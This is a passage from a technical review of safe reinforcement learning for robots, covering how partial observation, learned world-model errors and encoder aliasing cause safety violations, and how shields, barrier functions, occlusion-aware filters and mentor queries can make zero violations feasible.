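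Researchers already knew that agents with sublinear regret fall into traps. Sublinear regret is a much stronger demand, because such agents have to match what was possible from the beginning. Cohen and colleagues show that the weaker demand is dangerous too. Their theorem doesn't assume a finite number of states or a full view of the state, so it also covers agents with a single camera. They criticise the common assumption that an agent can reach every state from every other, because it rules out lasting harm.

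"Incapacitated" is a strong word for some of the cases the theorem covers. Cohen and colleagues note that a chess program can't destroy itself and is no worse for it. The theorem is also not an argument against agents that give up exploring. In one of their examples, an action gives no reward until some unknown time, if ever, while another always gives a reward of one half. An agent that weighs the probabilities tries the doubtful action early. After a failure at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is about 1%, and the agent does best never to try it again, though it may miss a lot of reward.

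### Training in simulation

In a simulator, a robot can drop the press any number of times without hurting anyone. If the simulator contains every hazard the robot will meet and reproduces the dynamics accurately, this answers the argument from the two levers, because the robot can learn the wiring in simulation before it reaches the real panel. The single-camera study took place entirely in simulation, so its early violations did no harm, and only those that remained at the end of training bear on whether the finished policy is safe.

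Plaut and his co-authors reply in both papers that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations once deployed, and that learned models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. They don't prove that agents must meet new situations, but the two-environment argument shows what follows if they do. Suppose two possible real environments differ only in a situation that the simulator lacks. Training in the simulator produces the same data for both, so the robot's first real encounter with that situation is the same gamble as the first pull of a lever.

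The more situations a simulator covers, the less often a robot trained in it has to guess. Suppose the simulator covers 99.9% of the situations in which the robot will have to act, and the robot goes through 10,000 of them. About ten will be new. If the robot doesn't know a safe action in any of the ten and must pick between two actions with a 50% chance of a violation each time, it can expect five violations, and its chance of avoiding them all is 1/1,024. With 99.99% coverage, about one situation will be new, and the chance of avoiding a violation rises to 50%. These estimates are pessimistic, because many unfamiliar situations probably have several harmless responses.

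Designers can also vary the simulator, for instance by wiring the levers one way in half the episodes and the other way in the rest. The robot then learns to look for clues to the wiring, such as a cable that runs to the press. If the real panel has no such clue, the robot still has to guess.

Li trained a humanoid robot's filters in a simulator and then retrained them on real walks, after which the robot collided less often. The drop was small enough to be due to chance, but we would expect a drop if the simulator had left out something that mattered for safety.

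## Errors in the learned model that judges what is safe

An agent with good sensors and long experience can still violate the safety rule if its learned model misjudges a situation. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Remark 3 lists such errors as the third reason for violations.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a latent safety filter, a design that several later studies have tested. The filter checks each action the robot's policy proposes. A world model encodes the current camera images as a latent state z and predicts the latent state z′ that the action would lead to. A value function V then scores z′. If the score is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the filter substitutes the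 action it rates safest.

The value function comes from a failure classifier ℓ, a network that gives a positive number to latent states that look safe and a negative one to those that look like failures. It satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) },

so V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot would meet if it did its best to stay safe from z onwards. V is negative for failures and also for states in which a failure is bound to follow, as when the toy car is too close to the obstacle to brake. But the whole calculation runs on imagined states. Nakamura and colleagues note that the robot can only promise to try to avoid failure in its own representation of the world.

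### Where the errors enter

The failure classifier can label a forbidden state safe. The transition model can predict the wrong next state, for instance that a car will stop before an obstacle when it will hit it. The encoder can discard the feature that determines whether a state is safe, so that a safe state and an unsafe one get the same latent state even though their images differ. This adds aliasing that the sensor did not cause. The safety predictor of Zhan and colleagues also works on latent states and is vulnerable to all these errors.

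Errors also pass from one part of the model to the next. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how later stages amplify a faulty encoding, so a strange prediction may come from the encoder. Testing one part alone can miss the problem. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), classifiers built on the DINO vision network were among the best at recognising failures in three simulated tasks, but filters built on the same network did not have the fewest violations in any of those tasks.

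Learning errors cause violations even when the task is easy and the sensor is good. Nakamura and colleagues simulated a car that drives at a fixed speed near one round obstacle. The filter received an image of the scene and the car's heading, which together nearly determine the state. They picked 250 starting states from which an exact calculation showed that the car could stay safe. The learned safety policy kept the car safe in 240 cases, and a policy trained on the true state and dynamics did so in 246. Since a safe course existed every time, the learned policy's ten crashes are almost certainly due to learning error.

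### From one step to a thousand

Suppose that at each step there is a 0.1% chance that a model error causes a violation. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, the length of a Safety Gym episode, this is about 63%.

| Chance of a violation per step | Chance of at least one in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
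| 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 1% |

An agent that should complete 99% of its episodes without a violation can afford only about one in 100,000 steps.

The 63% figure assumes that violations at different steps are independent. Without that assumption, a 0.1% chance per step still means an average of one violation per episode, but violations could occur in every episode or in only one out of 100, as with the two policies that shared this average.

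A trained network's errors are seldom independent, because similar inputs give similar outputs. If a robot's model classifies a glass door as open space, the robot may walk into the door on every visit, and so may every other robot that uses the same model. This can happen even when the model's overall error rate is tiny.

Shared errors also weaken a common safeguard: training several networks and treating disagreement among them as a warning. If five networks each independently missed a hazard 10% of the time, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 times. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show that such networks can be far from independent. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the old speed, so they kept agreeing, and their disagreement score stayed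 below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each latent state it predicts with the one computed from the next image. When the gap grows, it checks every latent state within a wider margin of its prediction and acts as if the worst of them were the true one. In the slippery zone the gap rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time. On a real robot arm that received delayed images, it prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. But the filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, and Cao and Bansal give no formal guarantee of safety.

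### Policies that find the model's mistakes

Planning makes errors more likely to matter, because a planner searches for actions that the model rates highly. Suppose a robot considers 200 fast but unsafe plans, and its model wrongly rates 1% of unsafe plans as safe. If these errors are independent, at least one unsafe plan passes the check 87% of the time. The robot then takes the fastest plan that passed, so it could act unsafely in most cases even though its model is right about 99% of unsafe plans.

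*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this effect for finite environments whose state the agent can see. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that, on any sufficiently rich set of policies, a model is either exploitable or ranks all policies correctly, unless it rates every policy as equally good. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not prevent exploitability.

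A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also limits its size. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, and let each step give a reward between 0 and 1. Let H be the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. Rearranged, the theorem says that the model and reality cannot each prefer a different policy by more than

ε = δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1)).

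With δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.09 for a horizon of 10 steps, out of a possible total reward of 10. For 100 steps it is 9 out of 100, and for 1,000 steps it is 500 out of 1,000. The bound is tight, meaning that errors of this size can do that much damage in some environment. The theorem is about reward, but it also covers safety if violations reduce the reward.

Policies do not always exploit errors in their models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards when swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that planning over a short horizon and replanning at every step may explain this. To keep a car safe, however, the horizon has to cover its stopping distance, even if the predictions get worse over that distance.

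### Learning what danger looks like

A failure classifier needs examples of failure to learn from. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) explains that to learn an accurate model, the agent must visit states that may be unsafe, but it could avoid all of those states only if it already knew the hazards.

Many researchers deal with this by causing failures on purpose. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Their training data included 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled sweets, and they labeled the visible failures by hand. Cao and Bansal used 3,000 recordings, 1,286 of which ended in failure, for a simulated arm that had to avoid toppling a vase. Researchers can't cause car crashes with pedestrians outside a simulator,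 and a simulator may lack the hazard that matters.

*GAFT* (2026), which deals with hazards for robots on rough ground, warns that a classifier trained on only a few failures may pick up on the texture or lighting of the scenes where they happened rather than on what caused them. Whether a log is dangerous depends on its position, the terrain and what the vehicle can climb over, so labeling a failure only as "collision" teaches the classifier little about the cause. An agent that trains on its own experience also records fewer new failures to learn from as it gets safer.

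Gaps in the data can make a filter either too cautious or overconfident, so one cannot assume that the model will err on the safe side. When Nakamura and colleagues trained their car's model without any right turns, the filter was too cautious and treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, by contrast, made their filter overconfident.

Labeling is another source of error. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could replace the person who labels the failures. However, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that such models can miss many failures. In its tests on single states, Gemini recognised 95.2% of non-failures but only 56.4% of failures, and GPT-5.5 recognised 91.2% and 52.8%. Robo-Brain2.5 recognised every non-failure but only 1.6%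 of failures. A filter trained on labels like these would learn to treat many failures as safe.

### The vehicle that stays on the hot plate

Kim and colleagues, who ran the rice and wax experiments, also simulated a case where a learned filter does the opposite of what it should. A vehicle can drive onto a round hot plate. The vehicle heats up while on the plate and cools twice as fast once off it. Its heat ranges from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.8 is a violation.

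In the ordinary camera image, the vehicle does not change colour while it is on the plate, so an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it drives off. An infrared image shows the heat at all times. Kim and colleagues recorded 4,000 random drives with both cameras and trained two filters, one on ordinary images and one on both kinds.

They then placed a cool, stationary vehicle on the plate. The filter with infrared images accelerated the vehicle off the plate before it overheated. The filter with ordinary images kept it there until it burned. In the recordings available to this filter, signs of burning appeared only when vehicles left the plate. The filter therefore predicted that only leaving could lead to a visible failure, so it learned to avoid observing the failure rather than to prevent it.

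This outcome was avoidable even with the ordinary camera. The vehicle started cool, so leaving at once was safe, and leaving is also the best action at any other temperature. An agent with the same camera and a correct model of heating would have driven off without needing to know how hot the vehicle was.

### Lifting the wax in time

In the wax experiment, where a robot arm had to lift a pan off a hotplate in time, Kim and colleagues compared three filters in 20 trials each:

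| Images in training | Images at run time | Trials in which the arm lifted the pan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 15% |
| Ordinary and infrared | Ordinary and infrared | 100% |
| Ordinary and infrared | Ordinary | 100% |

With only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval is 4% to 39% for the first filter and 80% to 100% for the others, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The third filter's world model had to reconstruct infrared images during training, which rewarded it for latent states that helped to predict the temperature. Kim and colleagues think the model learned how actions affect the temperature, for instance that lifting the pan reduces the risk. They could not tell whether the improvement came from better latent states or better predictions.

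The first filter's main fault was choosing the wrong action. It intervened, often well before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was. The third filter chose the right action but timed it less precisely than the filter with a live infrared camera. It intervened at an average infrared brightness of 0.52 with a spread of 0.21, compared with 0.70 and a spread of 0.07 for the filter with the camera.

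### What accuracy hides

For the hot-plate vehicle, Kim and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could tell safe images from unsafe ones using the output of each encoder. They also estimated the mutual information between the images and the safety label, as a share of the initial uncertainty about the label:

| Images | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
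| Ordinary | 86.4% | 73.8% | 18.2% |
| Infrared | 98.2% | 96.6% | 90.9% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.6% | 90.3% |

An accuracy of 86.4% is weak evidence that a classifier can recognise unsafe images, because most of the images were safe. If 80% of images are safe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 80% of the time but removes none of the uncertainty. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe images, partly corrects for this. Together, the two accuracy figures imply that the classifier with ordinary images recognised only between 48% and 61% of the unsafe ones. The estimate of mutual information also takes into account how confident each answer is, and it shows the difference between the two cameras most clearly. The estimate is a lower bound, so the ordinary images may contain somewhat more information than the table shows.

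A model can also have this fault even when its predictions are good on average. When both world models predicted 16 steps ahead on recorded drives, each wrongly predicted a safe outcome in 1.2% of cases. Yet only one of the two filters kept the vehicle from burning. The recordings came from random driving, and a policy that chooses the action predicted to be safest can spend far more time than random driving does in situations that its model gets wrong.

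The rice experiment, where an arm tilted an opaque bottle, shows the same thing. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model with only a camera scored 0.988 at predicting spills, and the model with a touch sensor scored 0.991. But when the two disagreed, the touch-sensor model was right 75% of the time. To let through only about 12% of spills, the camera filter had to stop the arm at a predicted spill probability of 2%, compared with 24% for the other filter, which is why it also stopped the arm for so many empty bottles.

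Mutual information cannot fully predict a filter's behavior either. In the wax experiment, it was about equally low for the filter that always lifted the pan and the one that usually left it, since both used the same camera. The arm could act safely without the missing information because lifting the pan was safe anyway.

### Aliasing that the encoder creates

A learned model can miss heat because an ordinary camera doesn't show it directly, but its encoder may also discard an obstacle that is visible. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball that has to roll through a U-shaped maze without touching the walls or a randomly placed block, which is visible in the camera images. A safety filter checks each proposed push and brakes the ball if the push looks unsafe.

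The comparison covered three encoders. The planner's encoder learned to predict how its latent state would change, without any safety labels. A second encoder learned the same task and also learned to predict whether an action was safe. A separate safety encoder learned only from the safety labels and condensed each scene into 20 numbers instead of 192.

To find out which encoders kept information about the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball, speed and push. They differed only in the block's position, which made the push safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. Mootz and colleagues also set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of all hazards.

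| Encoder | Scene pairs that the filter told apart | Safe actions refused | Hazards accepted, all | Hazards accepted, caused by the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 0% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| Planner's, with safety labels | 10% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The planner's encoder represented the safe and hazardous scenes almost identically, and adding safety labels to its training changed little. All three filters still roughly met the 2% limit, because walls caused many of the hazards and the ball's position and speed were enough to avoid those. The average therefore did not reveal the hazards that the encoder failed to distinguish from safe scenes.

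If the encoder maps two scenes to the same latent state, a classifier that receives only that state cannot tell them apart. The argument about two states with the same history applies here to the encoder's output instead of the camera's. But the camera images still contain the missing information, so a second encoder can recover it, which would be impossible if the images were identical.

Merging also makes a cautious filter refuse safe actions. Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and defined the overlap as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a hazard. If a filter makes one decision per cell and refuses every recorded hazard, it must also refuse all of these safe examples, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe examples it can refuse. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's encoder, 94–96% with safety labels, and 44–46% for the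 separate safety encoder. These values depend on the size of the cells, and a classifier that makes different decisions within a cell may refuse fewer safe actions.

Without a filter, the ball reached its goal in 72% of the episodes in which the goal was reachable. This fell to 39% with a filter that used the planner's encoder, and to 32% with added safety labels, because these filters kept stopping the ball. The filter with a separate safety encoder kept the rate at 72% and cut contacts with the block from 11% to 1% of all episodes. However, 6% of episodes ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% or less for the other two filters.

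### When a latent certificate holds for the real system

Even if an engineer proves with a barrier function that the latent state will never leave its safe region, the robot's safety still depends on what the encoder discarded. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes an example in which the latent model makes no errors, yet the proof gives no assurance that the robot is safe.

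The state has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. The system is safe as long as h = 1 − x₁ − x₂/2 is at least zero. Suppose x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ doubles every second. If x₂ starts at exactly 0, then h stays at 1 forever. If x₂ starts at 0.01, then h falls below zero after about eight seconds. The latent state stays at 0 in both cases, and the model predicts it perfectly. A monitor that compares predictions with observations, as Cao and Bansal's filter does, would find no error. No other monitor that receives only the latent states and actions could detect the failure either, however long its memory.

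The result is different if the discarded part stays within limits. Let φ be the barrier on the latent state and h the true safety margin. For each latent state, choose one real state as a reference, where φ must not exceed h. Mootz and colleagues prove that, if φ satisfies the barrier condition on the latent model and the system starts in the region that φ protects, then

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

Here γ is the largest error in the model's prediction of how the latent state moves, L is the steepest slope of φ, and α sets how quickly the barrier condition lets φ shrink. D is the furthest h can fall below its reference value among real states that share a latent state. The first term accounts for prediction errors, and D accounts for lost information. Because the lower limit is negative, it permits some violation. To guarantee safety, the engineer must add both terms to the barrier as a margin and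 check that the barrier condition still holds.

If the discarded part always shrinks back towards a bounded range, D is finite and a large enough margin may suffice. For linear systems, under some technical conditions, Mootz and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when safety does not depend on any part of the state that grows on its own and never affects what the encoder keeps. A designer can check this condition before training a policy.

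Another test used a cart that balances a pole on a track four metres long. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change can predict the pole's motion perfectly, but it discards the cart's position. In two simulated runs with identical latent histories, the cart ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 seconds in one run and 1.8 seconds in the other.

Finally, they trained 30 pairs of encoders in which the only difference was that one encoder also had to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This requirement cut the median estimated D from 0.80 to 0.03. The prediction error γ did not reflect the improvement, and was on average slightly higher for the better encoders. The estimated bound left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the requirement, but for none of the 29 encoders trained without it that the researchers could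 compare.

All 59 of these controllers still kept the cart on the track in the tests. The missing guarantee meant only that the latent state could not be used to rule out a violation. The 29 successes were not proofs of safety, because the researchers estimated γ and D from a limited number of runs.

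## Assumptions that make zero violations feasible

Better training can reduce violations without guaranteeing zero, as infrared images did for the filter that lifted the wax. Other algorithms are proven to have zero violations, including some for agents that can't see the whole state. These proofs don't contradict Remark 3, because each relies either on something the remark excludes, such as knowledge of the environment, or on the kind of safe action that the remark's unstated fourth premise rules out.

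### Shields built from a list of possible transitions

Carr and colleagues assume that the environment is partly known. Their agents still get partial observations, but the designer lists every possible transition, without its probability, and the readings each state can produce. Before training, a satisfiability solver (a program that searches for a way to meet a set of logical conditions) uses this information to find a collection of belief supports from which the agent can stay safe forever and still reach its goal. During training, the shield blocks every action that could lead out of this collection, and the learning algorithm chooses among the rest. The safety proof does not depend on what the algorithm learns, so learning errors can reduce reward but cannot make the agent unsafe.

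If the only rule is to avoid forbidden states, the model's list of transitions may include some that never happen, but it must not omit any that do. For example, a robot in the four-square corridor with oil on square 1 might know only that it is on square 2 or square 4, and its motors might carry it the wrong way one time in ten. A model that omits this slip would allow a move east, because in that model the move takes the robot from square 2 to the goal or leaves it at the wall in square 4. If both squares are equally likely, the move has a 5% chance of ending on the oil. If the model includes the slip, neither direction is safe, so no shield exists for this start. Listing a slip that never happens would not break the rule, but it would make the robot miss a safe route.

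When the agent must also reach a goal, the list has to be exact, because otherwise the shield might rely on a route that doesn't exist.

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or slipping past a faster robot. A violation ended the episode, so each of the 5,000 episodes could contain at most one. These are the average counts per task for one learning algorithm:

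| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem because the simulator and the shield use the same list of transitions. They confirm that the software works, but not that anyone could write such a list for a real robot. The last two rows show that an agent trained with a shield is not safe without it, although it comes close if the shield is removed gradually.

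Shields can help an agent learn. In the maze, a robot that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one, which could not crash, reached the exit after about 47. But a shield can also reduce reward. In another task, a rover with uncertain movements has to cross a grid without running out of energy, and the shield sends it back to recharge whenever bad luck could leave it stranded. In very short episodes, an unshielded rover often reached the goal in under 13 steps by taking that risk, while the shielded rover never reached it. The difference shrank as the episodes got longer.

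Computing each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds, for models of 37 to 5,976 states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) handles larger models by splitting them into parts, such as the quarters of a grid, and computing a small shield for each. Every part includes the states just across its border, so its shield can block a step into a forbidden state there. The agent may take only actions that all the small shields allow.

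In a task with 9,690 states, using small shields instead of a single one cut the computing time from 1,861 seconds to 450. With 49,235 states, the small shields took 4,601 seconds, while the single shield was unfinished after 100,000. The largest model for which a single shield finished had 10,368 states, about a fifth of 49,235. The listed sizes therefore show a smaller gain than the "two orders of magnitude larger" in the abstract, although the paper gives no total size for one other large task. Agents with small shields also had no violations. They reached their goal in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both kinds reached it 95% of the time.

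Even 49,235 states is very few for a robot with a camera. The robots in Zhan and colleagues' work move continuously through random arenas, and a shield for such a robot would need a list of the images its camera could capture from every position in every arena.

### How little an agent can know about its dynamics

Some agents need less than a full list of transitions. In *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) look for the least information that allows zero violations when the agent sees its whole state. In their model, the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, f is an unknown drift, and g determines how the action pushes the state. They prove that an agent with a single reading cannot guarantee zero violations, even if it knows g exactly, because at the edge of the safe region the drift might push the state out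 faster than the chosen action pushes it back.

Adding a history of any length changes the result. Suppose a boat is near a weir in an unknown current, and a moment ago it was moving towards the weir at 0.3 metres per second. The current changes gradually from place to place, so the boat will keep moving at about that speed if it keeps the same thrust. If each extra unit of thrust adds at least 0.5 metres per second in the other direction, raising the thrust by more than 0.6 units turns the boat around, and it never has to learn the current anywhere else.

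This method requires knowing roughly how strong the controls are and exactly which directions they push in. Together, the controls must also be able to act directly on every part of the state. The boat meets this condition if its thrust sets its velocity immediately, but the toy car does not, because braking changes its speed first and its position only later. The agent also needs enough power to make the correction, since a boat with a weak motor will go over the weir no matter how accurately it has measured the current.

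### Measurement errors with a known limit

An agent that doesn't see its exact state can still be safe if it knows how wrong its estimate might be. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) build this into a barrier function in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. An ordinary control barrier function h is positive in the safe region, and the controller may choose only actions for which

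rate of change of h ≥ −α(h).

The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. But the controller computes both sides from an estimated state, which may differ from the true one by up to ε. Dean and colleagues therefore subtract a safety margin, ε(A + B‖u‖), from the left side. A and B limit how quickly the terms in the condition can vary between nearby states. The margin grows with the size of the action u because a larger action amplifies errors in the controls' estimated effect. If the estimate is always within ε of the true state and some action always meets the stricter condition, the true state stays safe.

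Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at speed v. Let h be its distance from the wall, and let α(h) equal h per second. With a perfect sensor, the condition requires v to be at most h per second. If the sensor reads 2 metres but can be wrong by 0.5 metres, the robot must limit its speed to 1.5 metres per second because the wall could be only 1.5 metres away. This is needlessly slow if the wall is actually 2.5 metres away. If the sensor misses a glass door, its error exceeds 0.5 metres and the guarantee no longer holds.

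Dean and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Segway and used the condition to calculate how much error a learned vision system may have. They assume that states with the same reading lie close together. This assumption fails at the blind junction, where the pallet could be in either aisle. If ε is large enough to cover both positions, the robot has no permitted turn, so the method correctly finds no safe action, because none exists.

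### Hidden objects with a speed limit

Robots often face things that they cannot see at all, such as a cyclist behind a parked van. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, replace the unknown position of a hidden object with a region that must contain it. Their safety filter assumes that the robot's own dynamics are known and that nothing hidden moves faster than a known top speed. It then checks each command from the robot's planner:

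1. It marks the areas where an unseen object could be and draws a polygon around each.
2. It predicts how far each polygon could spread by multiplying the top speed by the time ahead. It adds a margin for the size of the robot and the object and for sensing errors.
3. It simulates a fallback manoeuvre, such as steering away from the hidden area, and checks that the robot would stay outside the spreading polygons. The manoeuvre must end in a state from which the robot can continue to stay clear.
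4. It chooses the command closest to the planner's that keeps the fallback available.

The fallback is a common safe action because it avoids a collision wherever the hidden object is and however it moves within the limit. Following the fallback also keeps it available at the next moment, so the filter can always find a permitted command, as the proof requires.

The robot must react early enough. Suppose it drives at 1 metre per second towards a hidden area, from which an object could emerge at the same speed. The gap between them closes at 2 metres per second. If the robot can change its speed by 1 metre per second every second, it needs two seconds to stop and then match the object's speed in reverse, and the gap shrinks by 2 metres in that time. The width of both adds another 0.6 metres, so the robot must react while the hidden area is at least 2.6 metres away. After that it can retreat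 as fast as the object advances, if the space behind it is free. If the object could move at 1.5 metres per second and the robot could not, retreating in a straight line would not keep the robot clear.

This avoids the problem Bouraine and colleagues raised, that no resting place stays safe forever among moving objects. The robot can keep moving instead of stopping, provided it has somewhere to go.

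Kim, Park and colleagues ran 100 random trials for each combination of robot type and number of obstacles, in a square 30 metres wide. The robots could see 10 metres in every direction except behind obstacles. At the highest obstacle densities, the filter completed 86% of trials with a robot that steers like a car and 70% with a robot that needs time to brake, better than the five methods it was compared with. In the remaining 14% and 30%, the robot either collided or had no permitted command left.

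The theorem does not fully cover these tests. It requires the filter to check every moment of the fallback, but the software checks only sampled times. It also assumes that the robot passes the check again whenever new readings arrive, but the robot may not pass if moving obstacles create a new hidden area close to it. The proof is about hidden objects, so a collision with a visible one would not contradict it.

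The paper also describes a test with real robots, modelled on an accident in which a bus hid an approaching vehicle from a pedestrian. A small wheeled robot drove toward a wall that hid another moving robot. With a filter that considered only visible obstacles, the robot reacted too late and the two collided. With OcclusionCBF, it steered away from the wall before the other robot came into view, and reached its goal. OcclusionCBF needed less than 5 milliseconds per command, so it is fast enough to use.

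### Starting from a policy that is already safe

An agent that knows one safe policy can fall back on it while learning a better one. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows a policy that stays within the safety limit by a margin, and knows that policy's average cost. It can only estimate the cost of the new policy it is learning. At the start of each episode, it chooses between the two policies at random, with weighted probabilities, and follows the chosen one for the whole episode.

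The weights come from a simple calculation. Let the limit be 1 violation per episode on average, let the known policy average 0.2, and suppose the new policy could average as many as 5, according to the most pessimistic estimate that fits the data. The agent then follows the known policy with probability

ψ = (5 − 1)/(5 − 0.2) = 0.83.

The average over both outcomes is at most 0.83 × 0.2 + 0.17 × 5 ≈ 1, which is the limit. As the agent gathers data, the pessimistic estimate falls, so the agent can use the new policy more often.

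The paper calls this "zero constraint violation", but it permits many violations in the ordinary sense. In one episode out of six, the agent follows a policy that might average five violations. In the first episode, the new policy is to act at random, and with ten-step episodes the same calculation gives that policy a probability of 8%. Another version sets a separate limit for each step, but these limits also apply to an expected cost.

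This method could not guarantee zero violations in the strict sense, even with better estimates. The known policy's cost cannot be negative and must stay below the limit, so the limit must be above zero, but ruling out violations would require an average cost of exactly zero.

The guarantee holds throughout training with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, up to one training run in 20 may break the limit. The theorem also assumes that the number of states is finite and that the agent observes them, so it does not apply to a robot with one camera.

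If the known policy is less safe than the designer thinks, the coin flip no longer guarantees that the agent stays within the limit. If the policy's true average is 1.5 violations per episode instead of 0.2, the mixture in the example could average 2.1, twice the limit. An agent that doesn't know this average can estimate it first by following the known policy for a while. With the limit and episode length above, δ = 0.05 and a million planned episodes, the paper's bound on the length of this phase is about 23,000 episodes.

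The guarantee on how close the agent gets to the best safe policy weakens as the margin between the known policy and the limit shrinks. The error bound contains a factor that grows with the inverse square of this margin, so a margin one tenth as large makes the factor 100 times as large. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes, the agent could then need 10,000 times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

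### Someone to ask

Plaut and colleagues, who proved that occasional advice cannot prevent catastrophe in every environment, also give an algorithm for mentors whose policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies from that class, each with a weight:

1. At randomly chosen steps, the agent asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have done something else.
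2. At other steps, it draws a candidate at random according to the weights and looks at the action this candidate proposes.
3. If the mentor has already recommended that action for a similar input, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks.

The first step keeps the number of mistakes low. The third limits the harm of each one by relying on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, the assumption that advice carries over to similar inputs. They note that some such assumption is necessary, because without one a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, and the agent cannot avoid all such departures.

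Under these assumptions, the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's tends to zero as the number of steps T grows. So does the share of steps at which the agent asks. How fast this happens depends on n, the number of values that describe an input. The main factors in the two bounds are T^(−1/(2n+1)) for the gap and T^(−1/(4n+2)) for the share of questions. For a million steps they are:

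| Values per input, n | Factor for the gap in survival | Factor for the share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The full bounds also contain constants and logarithms, so the table shows only how quickly the guarantee weakens as n grows. With ten values, the agent must take 10⁴² steps before the first factor falls to 0.01. An image in the single-camera study has 12,288 values, so the theorem would be useful in practice only with a far more compact description of each scene. The algorithm may do better than its bounds, but showing that would require tests.

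Local generalisation can also fail. In their paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, advice about one could be wrong for the other. They argue that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent only needs to recognise when an input is unfamiliar. The paper also extends the guarantee to reward, so that the agent earns nearly as much as the mentor even when some errors are permanent, but the agent must observe the state at every step.

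If two scenes produce the same camera image but require opposite moves, a mentor can't teach the agent to choose the right move from the image alone. A mentor who sees only the image can't tell the scenes apart either. One who sees more can give the right answer, but the agent would have to ask every time it sees that image, because the right answer may be different the next time.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent will be safer than its mentor. If the mentor has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the theorem guarantees the agent a chance of about 90%.

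### A rule against causing accidents

A designer can also make zero violations feasible by requiring less of the agent rather than assuming more about the world. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) does this with a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on all sides, cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it, so no car that drives on such roads can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. The model instead requires that a car never cause an accident, and it formalizes this requirement as rules that a computer can check.

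The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front. Suppose that car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the cars start at speeds v_front and v_rear, the one behind stops in time if the gap is at least

v_rear ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_rear + aρ)²/(2b) − v_front²/(2B).

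The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 56.5 metres.

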